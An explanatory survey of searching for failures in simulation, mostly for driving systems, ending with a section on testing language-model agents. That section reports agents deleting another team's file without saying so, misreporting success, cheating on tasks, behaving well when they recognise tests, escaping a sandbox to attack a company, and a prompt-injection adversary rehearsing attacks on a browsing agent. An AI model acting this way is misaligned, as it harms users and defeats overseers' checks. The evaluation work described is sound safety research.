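In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues predict only whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. They consider this easier than predicting the score, which depends on how the whole driving system behaves. The tester first runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario parameters. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios, which run in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80% and in the expensive one otherwise. At the end, the tester reruns failures from the cheap simulator in the expensive one to confirm them.

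The researchers tested two systems that also drive real research vehicles. Autoware Mini ran in the high-fidelity simulator CARLA and in a low-fidelity simulator that supplied the true positions of obstacles. Its test scenarios were a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran on a highway in the high-fidelity simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad. The low-fidelity simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the high-fidelity ones. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per session, over six sessions of each kind.

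| Search method | Pedestrian (3 hours) | Cut-in (2.5 hours) | Highway (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the expensive-only search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. The session times don't include the expensive runs that confirmed failures afterward.

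In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate, which followed the method of Jodat and colleagues, did worse than searching with the high-fidelity simulator alone. It saved time on each scenario, so the search evaluated 825 per session instead of 320. But it directed the search to less useful scenarios, and only about 10% of those evaluated were failures, compared with 40% without the surrogate.

Speed doesn't explain SimFusion's results either. In the cut-in scenario, it evaluated slightly fewer scenarios than the search using the high-fidelity simulator alone, 305 compared with 320, yet found 37% more failures. It also found more failures than choosing a simulator at random for each scenario, 17% more for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. This implies that random choice found about 36 failures per session on the highway, more than twice as many as the search using the high-fidelity simulator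 alone and about as many as the surrogate. Most of the gain there seems to come from mixing the simulators, and a smaller part from predicting when they agree. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the two simulators lead a search toward different scenarios, which may be why mixing them helps.

SimFusion also found more varied failures. The researchers grouped all failures by how the runs unfolded, and SimFusion's failures covered 88% to 100% of the groups, depending on the scenario. The expensive-only search covered 60% to 83%, and the surrogate covered 11% to 55%.

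Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a pedestrian session. Spreading that time over six sessions raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate, including its own training. If the tester ran only one pedestrian session, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the expensive-only search. The classifier therefore saves time only if the tester uses it for at least two sessions.

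SimFusion also missed some failures. The researchers used the expensive simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and on the highway 16% did. During the search, about 170 scenarios per pedestrian session ran only in the cheap simulator. If most of these passed, the search missed roughly 30 failures per session, compared with the 247 it found. A tester who only wants examples to fix may accept that, but it would be a serious mistake to treat passes in the cheap simulator as evidence of safety.

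### Learning which simulator settings to reduce

Many simulators have dozens of settings that trade realism for speed, and an engineer may not know which ones matter for a particular driving system. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) learn the settings automatically while also learning which scenarios cause failures. They use a commercial driving simulator from Applied Intuition with 16 settings, such as the update rate, shadows, how far the camera sees and how often the laser beams reflect.

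During training, each scenario runs once with the recommended settings and once with reduced ones. The reduced settings succeed if they give the same verdict and take less than a chosen share of the full running time. The method keeps a separate record of successes and failures for every value of every setting. Before each run, it draws a plausible success rate for each value from that record and, for each setting, picks the value with the highest draw. Draws vary more for values with short records, so the method keeps trying those values until it has enough evidence. It learns the scenario parameters in the same way, except that a value succeeds when the system under test fails in the run with the recommended settings.

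After 500 training rounds, the best version found failures about 18 times as fast as random testing with the recommended settings. Better scenarios raised the share of runs that revealed a failure from 17% to 74%, a factor of 4.4, and each run took a quarter of the time. Training ran every scenario twice, but the method overtook random testing within 50 to 80 minutes. On two new types of scenario, starting with the learned settings produced 50% to 100% more failures than learning the settings again.

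The result depended on the time limit for reduced runs. The method was 18 times as fast as random testing with a limit of 30% of the full running time, but 8 and 9 times as fast with limits of 20% and 40%. Each figure comes from 100 evaluation runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. Random testing found a failure in one of every six runs, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles rare failures. If only one run in 1,000 failed, settings that hid every failure would still give the right verdict 99.9% of the time. The method would count those settings as successful until the search had found enough failures to show otherwise.

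Schlichting and colleagues assume that each setting affects the result independently. A low update rate or a short camera viewing distance may be harmless alone, but together they could let the car drive into an obstacle before it reacts. Separate records for the two settings can't represent this interaction. In all three versions, the method chose the lowest update rate, two per second. At that rate, a car moving at 11.2 m/s travels 5.6 m between updates.

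Varying only the update rate may save little. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, for a June 2026 conference) compared rates of 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second in the simulator MetaDrive. For 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios, moving from one rate to the next changed the driving score by less than 5 percentage points. Yet a search that chose the frame rate for each scenario was only 16.8% more efficient than one that always used 60 frames per second. Its advantage came early, and by the end of the budget the worst scenarios found by the two searches did not differ significantly.

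In preliminary tests, the search used too many runs at low frame rates and settled on misleading scenarios, so Osikowicz and colleagues added a 10% chance of forcing a run at the highest frame rate, whatever the model predicted. A Gaussian process had no predictive power with their 461 numbers per scenario, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained 83% of the variation in scores.

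### What the methods assume

| Method | What it takes from cheap runs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Backward algorithm | One complete failure | A similar failure exists in the expensive simulator |
| MF-RL-falsify | The results of individual actions | The adversary visits the same states many times |
| Waymo's method | Graded scores | The cheap score's errors average out, or follow a pattern that a few full evaluations reveal |
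| SimFusion | Verdicts and scores where it predicts agreement | The scenario parameters show where the simulators agree |
| SAVME | Verdicts with reduced settings | Each setting acts independently, and one combination suits every scenario |

The dark-clothing failure is hard for all of these methods to find if the cheap simulator has no detector. SimFusion could learn to send dark clothing to the expensive simulator, but only if the paired runs include enough examples. If 1% of pedestrians wear clothing that dark, 500 random pairs would contain about five. Waymo's model would need a full evaluation of such a case, and the cheap simulator's scores would not help choose one. Osikowicz and colleagues force some runs in the expensive simulator, which gives the search a chance of finding such failures. That chance is no better than with random testing, however, if the search uses a misleading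 model to pick the scenarios for those runs.

The tester must also have made clothing a scenario parameter. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that existing multi-fidelity methods, including those that combine simulation with tests on real vehicles, start from predefined parameters. It proposes taking scenarios and their parameters from historical crash records. A tester could then pass these scenarios and parameters to any of the searches above.

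## Which simulated failures are plausible and real

A search returns a list of runs that ended in failure, and engineers have to decide which of them to act on. That depends on whether the situation could occur in real use, whether any driving system could have avoided the failure, and whether it would also happen outside the simulator. The answers can differ, as they do for these four crosswalk failures:

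| Failure | Could the situation occur? | Could a driving system avoid it? | Would it happen on a road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone jumps from the curb when the car is 5 m away | Yes, rarely | Not by braking | Yes |
| A pedestrian reverses direction every 0.1 s to stay in front of the car | No | Perhaps, by stopping early | No |
| The detector misses someone in dark clothing | Yes | Yes | Only if the simulated images are accurate enough |
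| An error in the physics engine throws the car off an empty road | Yes, the road is ordinary | No | No |

In the first case, the car covers the 5 m in 0.45 s, before its driving system has reacted. Better braking can't fix that, but the engineers might decide that the car should pass crowded curbs more slowly. To fix the third failure, they need to repair the detector. The fourth is a bug in the simulator.

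### Keeping the adversary plausible

The likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing is useful only to the extent that its disturbance model is realistic. Suppose a model draws a pedestrian's acceleration independently every 0.1 s from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s². Someone who starts walking accelerates at about 2 m/s² for 0.7 s, which is four standard deviations at each of seven steps. Each step lowers the log-probability by 4²/2 = 8, so the model makes the whole movement e⁵⁶ times less likely than standing still, even though pedestrians routinely start walking at crosswalks. A pedestrian who walks at constant speed into the side of a stopped car has zero acceleration and receives no penalty. Training an adversary on this model will therefore favor the second behavior, which can produce collisions like those that Koren and colleagues blamed on the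 pedestrian.

Hard limits are a simpler way to keep simulated failures plausible. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) restricted pedestrians in its search to speeds of 1 to 5 m/s and directions between 40° and 160°. Such limits can exclude real cases, such as a pedestrian sprinting at 7 m/s. An adversary can also combine values that are each allowed but impossible together. For example, if the only rule is that acceleration stays within 3 m/s², a pedestrian may lurch forward and backward ten times a second.

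A third approach is to learn what normal traffic looks like and penalize departures from it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on recorded traffic and then steers it toward collisions. The search minimizes a failure loss plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered traffic departs from the model's normal traffic. Only a few vehicles are steered, and a small language model first rejects candidate vehicles that are off the road, have no plausible conflict with the tested car's route, or are parked without blocking it. The method found 9% more collisions than the best alternative on one driving dataset and 21% more on another.

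If the traffic model gives a particular crash probability P, the gentlest steering that always produces that crash has a divergence of log(1/P), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million crash. The penalty is the same for a real one-in-a-million crash and for an impossible one to which the model wrongly gives that probability. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to correct the error. Guo and colleagues also warn that steering too strongly produces implausible behavior. Their filter for parked vehicles removes some strange scenarios, but it could also remove one in which a parked car suddenly pulls out.

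Simulated traffic can behave implausibly even without an adversary. When a tester replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this lack of reaction as the reason to use simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds to the tested car.

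### Braking tests and rules of the road

The simplest test of avoidability considers only braking. A vehicle closing on an obstacle at speed v, with a gap g left, must decelerate at v²/(2g) or more to avoid hitting it. If its brakes can't do that, braking can't prevent the collision. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied this kind of test to the nine truck collisions its diffusion sampler found. In four of them, the required deceleration exceeded the truck's peak braking of 7 m/s². The study classed these four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures.

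The result depends on when the tester applies the formula. When a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 11.2 m/s, a system that reacted instantly would have to brake at 6.3 m/s² to stop in time, which the car's brakes can deliver. After this system's reaction time of 0.5 s, only 4.4 m remain and the car would need 14.3 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver.

The test makes almost any collision look unavoidable if it is applied too late, because the gap shrinks toward zero. In the truck runs, the required deceleration passed the limit on average only 0.23 s before impact, while the time to collision fell below 1.5 s, the study's threshold for a near miss, on average 2.24 s before impact. A collision was unavoidable if the other vehicle had only just entered the lane, but if it had been there for a second or more, the truck could have braked sooner. In that case, the planner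 may be to blame for some of the four as well.

The five planner failures are also ambiguous. The searcher had shifted the other vehicle's position in the data that the truck's software received, so a collision that a driver could have avoided by knowing the true position may have been unavoidable for the software. Warner and colleagues also left open whether any of the collisions would happen outside the simulator.

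Rule-based tests compare the run with what a careful driver should have done. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, describes a competent driver who takes 0.4 s to recognize a dangerous cut-in and another 0.75 s to start braking, at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). A collision counts as preventable if this driver could have avoided it. Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s and another vehicle cuts in at 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5.75 m before the reference driver brakes and by another 1.6 m during braking, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. If the vehicle cuts in more than about 7.4 m ahead and the car still hits it, the collision therefore counts as the car's failure.

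Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, assigns blame differently. It requires a gap large enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the car doesn't accelerate during its reaction time t, that gap is

vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v and u are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, and b and B are their decelerations. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car in the example needs about 40 m. A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead has broken the rule, although the car can easily avoid a collision. The rules also require the car to brake until it has restored the gap, so if it doesn't and a crash follows, both are at fault.

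Such verdicts depend on the numbers the tester assumes. If the car can also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap drops to 27 m. In the case of the person who jumps from the curb, a braking test classes the crash as unavoidable, but the car could still be at fault for its speed under a rule that requires caution near pedestrians.

### Failures that don't repeat

The easiest way to check whether a failure is real is to run the same scenario again in the same simulator. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reran scenarios on five combinations of driving system and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the combination and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A set-up that tested only lane keeping had the lowest rate, and CARLA was more consistent than BeamNG.

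Some of the differences between runs look like ordinary bad luck. In one scenario, the car narrowly avoided a cyclist in the first run and hit the cyclist in the second. Other differences make no physical sense. In another scenario, nothing happened in the first run, but in the fifth the car became unstable, left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building.

Game-engine simulators can give different results across runs even when the tester fixes the random seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes these differences to the physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. The driving software can also cause them. If it runs as a separate program, a message that arrives a few milliseconds late can change its next decision.

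In a large search, this inconsistency produces false discoveries. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 scenarios always fail and the rest fail by chance in 1% of runs. Running each scenario once finds about 15 failures, 10 of them due to chance. Rerunning those 15 scenarios removes nearly all of the chance failures and adds only 15 runs to the original 1,000. But if the randomness comes from the driving system itself, a 1% crash rate in ordinary traffic is a serious defect, and a tester who discards every failure that doesn't repeat will lose the evidence of it.

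Repeating runs also finds failures that a single run misses. Amini and colleagues ran each random scenario several times and kept the worst result. They found between 12 and 888 more failures than with one run each, though this also took more runs. To reduce the number of runs, they trained classifiers that use a single run to recognize scenarios with inconsistent results. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number, were 82% to 96% on three of the set-ups.

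*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gets repeatable results, by recording the messages between the parts of a driving system during a full simulation and then replaying them to the planning software alone. This reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and took 44% to 78% less time than repeating the full simulations. Replay makes debugging easier, but it doesn't correct anything unrealistic in the original simulation.

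### Repeating a failure in a second simulator

Multi-fidelity searches rely on the higher-fidelity simulator, but two high-fidelity simulators can disagree. Borg and colleagues tested the same pedestrian-warning system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators with detailed physics. They removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, and an evolutionary search then produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom the system had not detected.

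| Violations found in | Number | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 45 were still dangerous there, but the system detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, because the two simulators moved them slightly differently and a near miss depends on both reaching the same place at almost the same moment. All 24 Pro-SiVIC violations that disappeared in PreScan did so for this second reason.

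Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions from the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only conclusion that held in both was that the system failed in every generated scenario at 72 km/h or more. The 90% figure doesn't show that Pro-SiVIC is more realistic, because nobody ran the scenarios with a real car.

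One response is to trust only failures on which simulators agree. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested three lane-keeping networks in BeamNG and Udacity, a simulator originally built for teaching. They grouped similar roads and multiplied each group's failure probabilities from the two simulators, so a group where the car always failed in one simulator but never in the other got a probability of zero. They compared the results with those from a third simulator, which closely models a real 1:16-scale self-driving car.

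Each of the three networks drove once with ordinary simulated images and once with images altered to look real, which gave six cases. In four of them, the two simulators' combined result correlated better with the third simulator than either did alone. For one network with ordinary images, the correlation was 0.71 for the pair and 0.65 and 0.58 for the individual simulators. With altered images, the pair's correlation was only 0.46. The advantage of pairing is therefore modest, and it was measured against a simulated toy-sized car rather than a real car on a road.

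An earlier method runs a separate search in each simulator and combines the results afterward, so each search can spend time on failures that occur in only one. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead run every scenario in two simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, favors scenarios that score badly in both, with little difference between the scores. They tested lane-keeping systems with three simulators and called a failure valid if it didn't depend on which simulator they used. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the earlier method and 47% for a search in one simulator. MultiSim also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as the earlier method, though with one pair of simulators it was slower to find the first.

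Agreement between two simulators is good evidence only if both can show the failure. If one has no object detector, requiring agreement will remove every failure in which the detector misses someone in dark clothing. Sorokin and colleagues therefore define a valid failure as one that recurs in a simulator with equivalent capabilities. Two similar simulators may also share an error, such as tires that grip too well, and so both produce a failure that no real car would have.

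### Repeating a failure on a test track

A test track can settle some of these doubts. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed copy of a California test site in a simulator and ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in both places. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The centers of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

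Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the requirement. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Two of the seven had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failures, and two had passed comfortably.

| Result in the simulator | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
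| Passed, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator clearly helped to choose dangerous tests, since 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) were unsafe after a simulated failure but only 1 of 15 after a simulated pass. In one of the five, the car hit the dummy. But those 8 runs came from only two tests, so the 62.5% rate is weak evidence about simulated failures in general. Some of the unsafe runs were also not close to being collisions. The car's side is only 0.95 m from its center, so a pedestrian 2.4 m from the center can be almost 1.5 m from the car.

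The same test can fail on the track for different reasons. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and driving on. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. An engineer who compares only pass and fail results could therefore count a simulated failure as confirmed when a different defect caused the failure on the track.

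A simulated failure may be real even if it doesn't recur on the track, because the track run can also differ from the intended test. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person triggered it when a timer ran out. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. To separate these differences from simulator error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using values measured on the track. The worst mismatch between the simulated and real paths was still about 5 to 11 meters or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. One likely cause was a slight slope that the simulator may have modeled imprecisely, making the simulated car turn more sharply.

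Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run. The researchers left out one group of simulated failures because they were hard to stage with the equipment. So the failures that developers can confirm on a track are mostly simple, slow ones.

### Worlds generated by video models

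Simulators that generate video with a trained model need no hand-built scene or physics engine. Waymo (2026) announced one, its World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments, and produces camera images and laser scans. Engineers control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of roads and traffic, or text.

Waymo's model can be used to test situations that are missing from a company's recordings, such as a tornado, an elephant or a wrong-way truck blocking the road. It can also show what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes do this less well because their images degrade when the car moves too far from the recorded route. Waymo's model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes all of the car's sensors.

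Longer scenes take more computation and make image quality harder to maintain. Waymo says a more efficient version dramatically reduces the computation but gives no figures. It also published no measurements of how well results in the generated world match those on the road, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out at the time.

Google DeepMind has published much more about its tests of robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting the video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show if the robot makes a given series of movements. The robot's policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed its task. The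 researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks.

The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. For the best policy, unfamiliar objects to pick up hurt most, followed by a new background, and extra toys on the table hurt least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but that figure is imprecise because there were so few kinds of change to compare.

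A simulator that ranks policies correctly is good enough for choosing between them, but not for finding failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of real trials and 60% of generated ones. The simulator may still rank the robot's policy correctly against others, but 40% of the generated trials fail, compared with 20% of the real ones, so at least half of the generated failures are spurious.

To look for unsafe behavior, the researchers also generated scenes containing a hazard and an ambiguous request, and used a language model to keep only those in which safety depended on both. In the video model's predictions, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Both failures happened again when the researchers staged the scenes with real props, so a video model can reveal real failures. The paper doesn't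 report what share of the predicted failures recurred.

### Why a strong search finds the simulator's mistakes

DeepMind's researchers generated and filtered scenes, but they didn't run an optimizing search against the video model. Such a search would put more pressure on the simulator's errors. Suppose the true safety margin in a set of scenarios is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. The simulator adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. On average, the error then accounts for

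1²/(2² + 1²) = 20%

of any departure from the mean. A scenario with a simulated margin of −1 m is 7 m below the mean, so about 1.4 m of that is error, and the expected true margin is +0.4 m. Only about a third of the scenarios with this score would really fail, even though the simulator is accurate to within 1 m in most runs. The search has selected the runs in which the error happened to point toward failure.

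Errors in a generated world can be much larger than this. Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. If a car or pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of a moving vehicle, the margin would drop to zero within one frame. If such errors cause a crash in one of every 1,000 runs, and the driving system has a real crash in one of every 100,000, about 99% of the crashes in the simulator are spurious. If the developers make the driving system ten times safer, that share rises to 99.9%.

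Random testing would find these crashes in the same proportion, but a learned adversary can raise that proportion by learning what triggers the error. If objects tend to appear when the robot handles small items, the adversary will fill the table with small items. A likelihood penalty won't stop this, because the disturbance model covers only what the adversary chooses, and small items on a table are plausible. The implausible event, an object appearing, comes from the video model.

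Scoring adds another weakness. An ordinary simulator can calculate the miss distance because it stores the pedestrian's exact position, which a generated video doesn't include. People can't watch 100,000 runs, so Choromanski and colleagues plan to have a vision-language model score them. That would give a search a second model whose mistakes it can exploit.

Generating the same situation several times with different random seeds removes errors that occur by chance, but not those that the adversary has learned to trigger reliably. Detecting those requires a different kind of simulator or a physical test. DeepMind's researchers recommend combining large-scale generated tests with a few careful trials on hardware. This works as long as the search doesn't return more spurious failures than people have time to check.

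## Searching for failures of language-model agents in simulated workplaces

A language-model agent is a language model that does a job by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Developers search for its failures much as they do for a car's, except that they often use language models to simulate the workplace and judge the result.

### The parts of the search

Faisal describes a typical failure in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

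The system under test here is the agent. The simulator consists of the tools, the files and the other people. Some of these are real programs, and a second language model plays others. The scenario parameters include the task and the contents of the store, and a disturbance might be a message from a colleague halfway through the run. A run lasts from the first instruction to the agent's final report.

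Like other yes-or-no failures, an agent's failure has no miss distance to guide a search, so testers often use a grade from a *judge*, usually another language model that reads the record of the run. They can also use the probability that the agent's model assigned to a harmful response, even if the model gave a different response.

Long runs are expensive because the model usually rereads the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 1.3 million tokens, in a 50-step run and about four times as many in a 100-step run. Using a second model to simulate the tools roughly doubles the total. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a 50-step run with both models costs about $5, so finding a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would cost about $500,000 by random testing. Storing the model's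 earlier computations lowers the price of each run, but random testing still needs the same number of runs.

### What fidelity means for an agent

A high-fidelity workplace needs tools that behave like real ones. A language model simulating a file system may list a file that the agent deleted three steps earlier, and the agent's confused reaction would be a spurious failure. Real tools avoid this problem but can do damage. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

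The scene also has to look like real use to the agent. An inbox with three emails, or a password left in an obvious place, may reveal that the task is a test. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A true failure rate of 1% then appears as 0.1%, and more runs don't correct the error. Tests can also overstate the failure rate if an agent treats an obviously artificial task as a game and breaks rules it would follow at work.

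Researchers can check a simulator's realism against records of real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2%. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A simulator that produced such reports in 30% of similar tasks, or in none of 1,000, would probably be unrealistic in some way.

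### Language models as simulators

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early simulator of this kind. The language model GPT-4 simulated the tools, so a tester could try an agent on a bank account or a door lock without building the tools for either. Another model judged whether the agent had done something risky. Human reviewers considered 68.8% of the failures valid and possible in the real world.

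In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a model called the auditor has a larger role. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor then invents the details, plays both the users and the tools, and adapts to what the agent does. A judge model scores the conversation afterward. According to a third-party summary of *Petri*, the auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. This resembles the saved states of the backward algorithm and avoids repeating the opening steps.

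Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models on 111 seed instructions each. The tests produced deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic emphasizes that a researcher can test a new idea with minutes of hands-on work. Each run still needs many calls to the auditor and to the agent's model. The Rundown AI lists Meridian Labs as Petri's current maintainer.

Petri suits falsification because it searches many situations for any sign of trouble. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often and how severely one chosen behavior occurs. It generates the scenarios automatically, and its first release covered four behaviors in 16 models. Anthropic's practical reason for generating new tests quickly is that old ones leak into the training data of later models. Because Bloom measures frequency in scenarios that a model wrote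 to test for the behavior, the result is not a failure probability in the sense used so far. These scenarios may be much more provocative than ordinary work.

### How often the judge is wrong

Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. As with the video simulator for robots, this supports using the scores to compare models, but not treating them as accurate failure rates.

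Model judges do best on clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files. It checked a model judge against human review and found the judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Adding tests that the agent couldn't see improved detection only slightly.

A monitor's missed failures are harder to count than its false alarms, as with a low-fidelity simulator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its model-based monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

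*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains command-line tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. The program reliably detects the planted cheats but may miss other shortcuts that an agent finds.

### When random testing is enough

Some agents fail so often that a clever search isn't worth the effort. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. The table uses the random-testing formulas from earlier, assuming independent runs.

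| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs to measure the rate within 10% (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | 59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 1,150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | 2,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 12,400 |

At $5 per run, seeing GPT-6.2 Astra cheat would cost less than $2,000. Comparing the best models takes far more runs. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so Claude's lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times would help only partly. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4% however often the tester repeats them, and the tester needs new scenarios to learn how typical that scenario is.

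Judge errors also matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. A true rate of 62.8% would appear as 57%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 0.8% would appear as 1.7%.

The choice of scenarios can change the result even more. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Neither figure predicts how often it cheats at a particular company, because that company's tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat.

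In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, a million chances would produce 8,000 cases of cheating. As agents approach a rate near zero, random testing becomes as inefficient for them as it is for a good driving system.

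### An attacker that can rehearse

Attackers cause some rare failures deliberately. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversarial model trained to look for such attacks on the company's browsing agent.

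The adversary is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browsing agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The adversary uses the record to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times. The record gives more guidance than a plain pass or fail. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

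Adaptive stress testing penalizes unlikely behavior because, for example, pedestrians rarely try to get hit. That penalty isn't needed here, since a real attacker will choose the most effective message available, however unusual. The simulated attacker only has to be limited to actions an outsider could take, such as sending an email.

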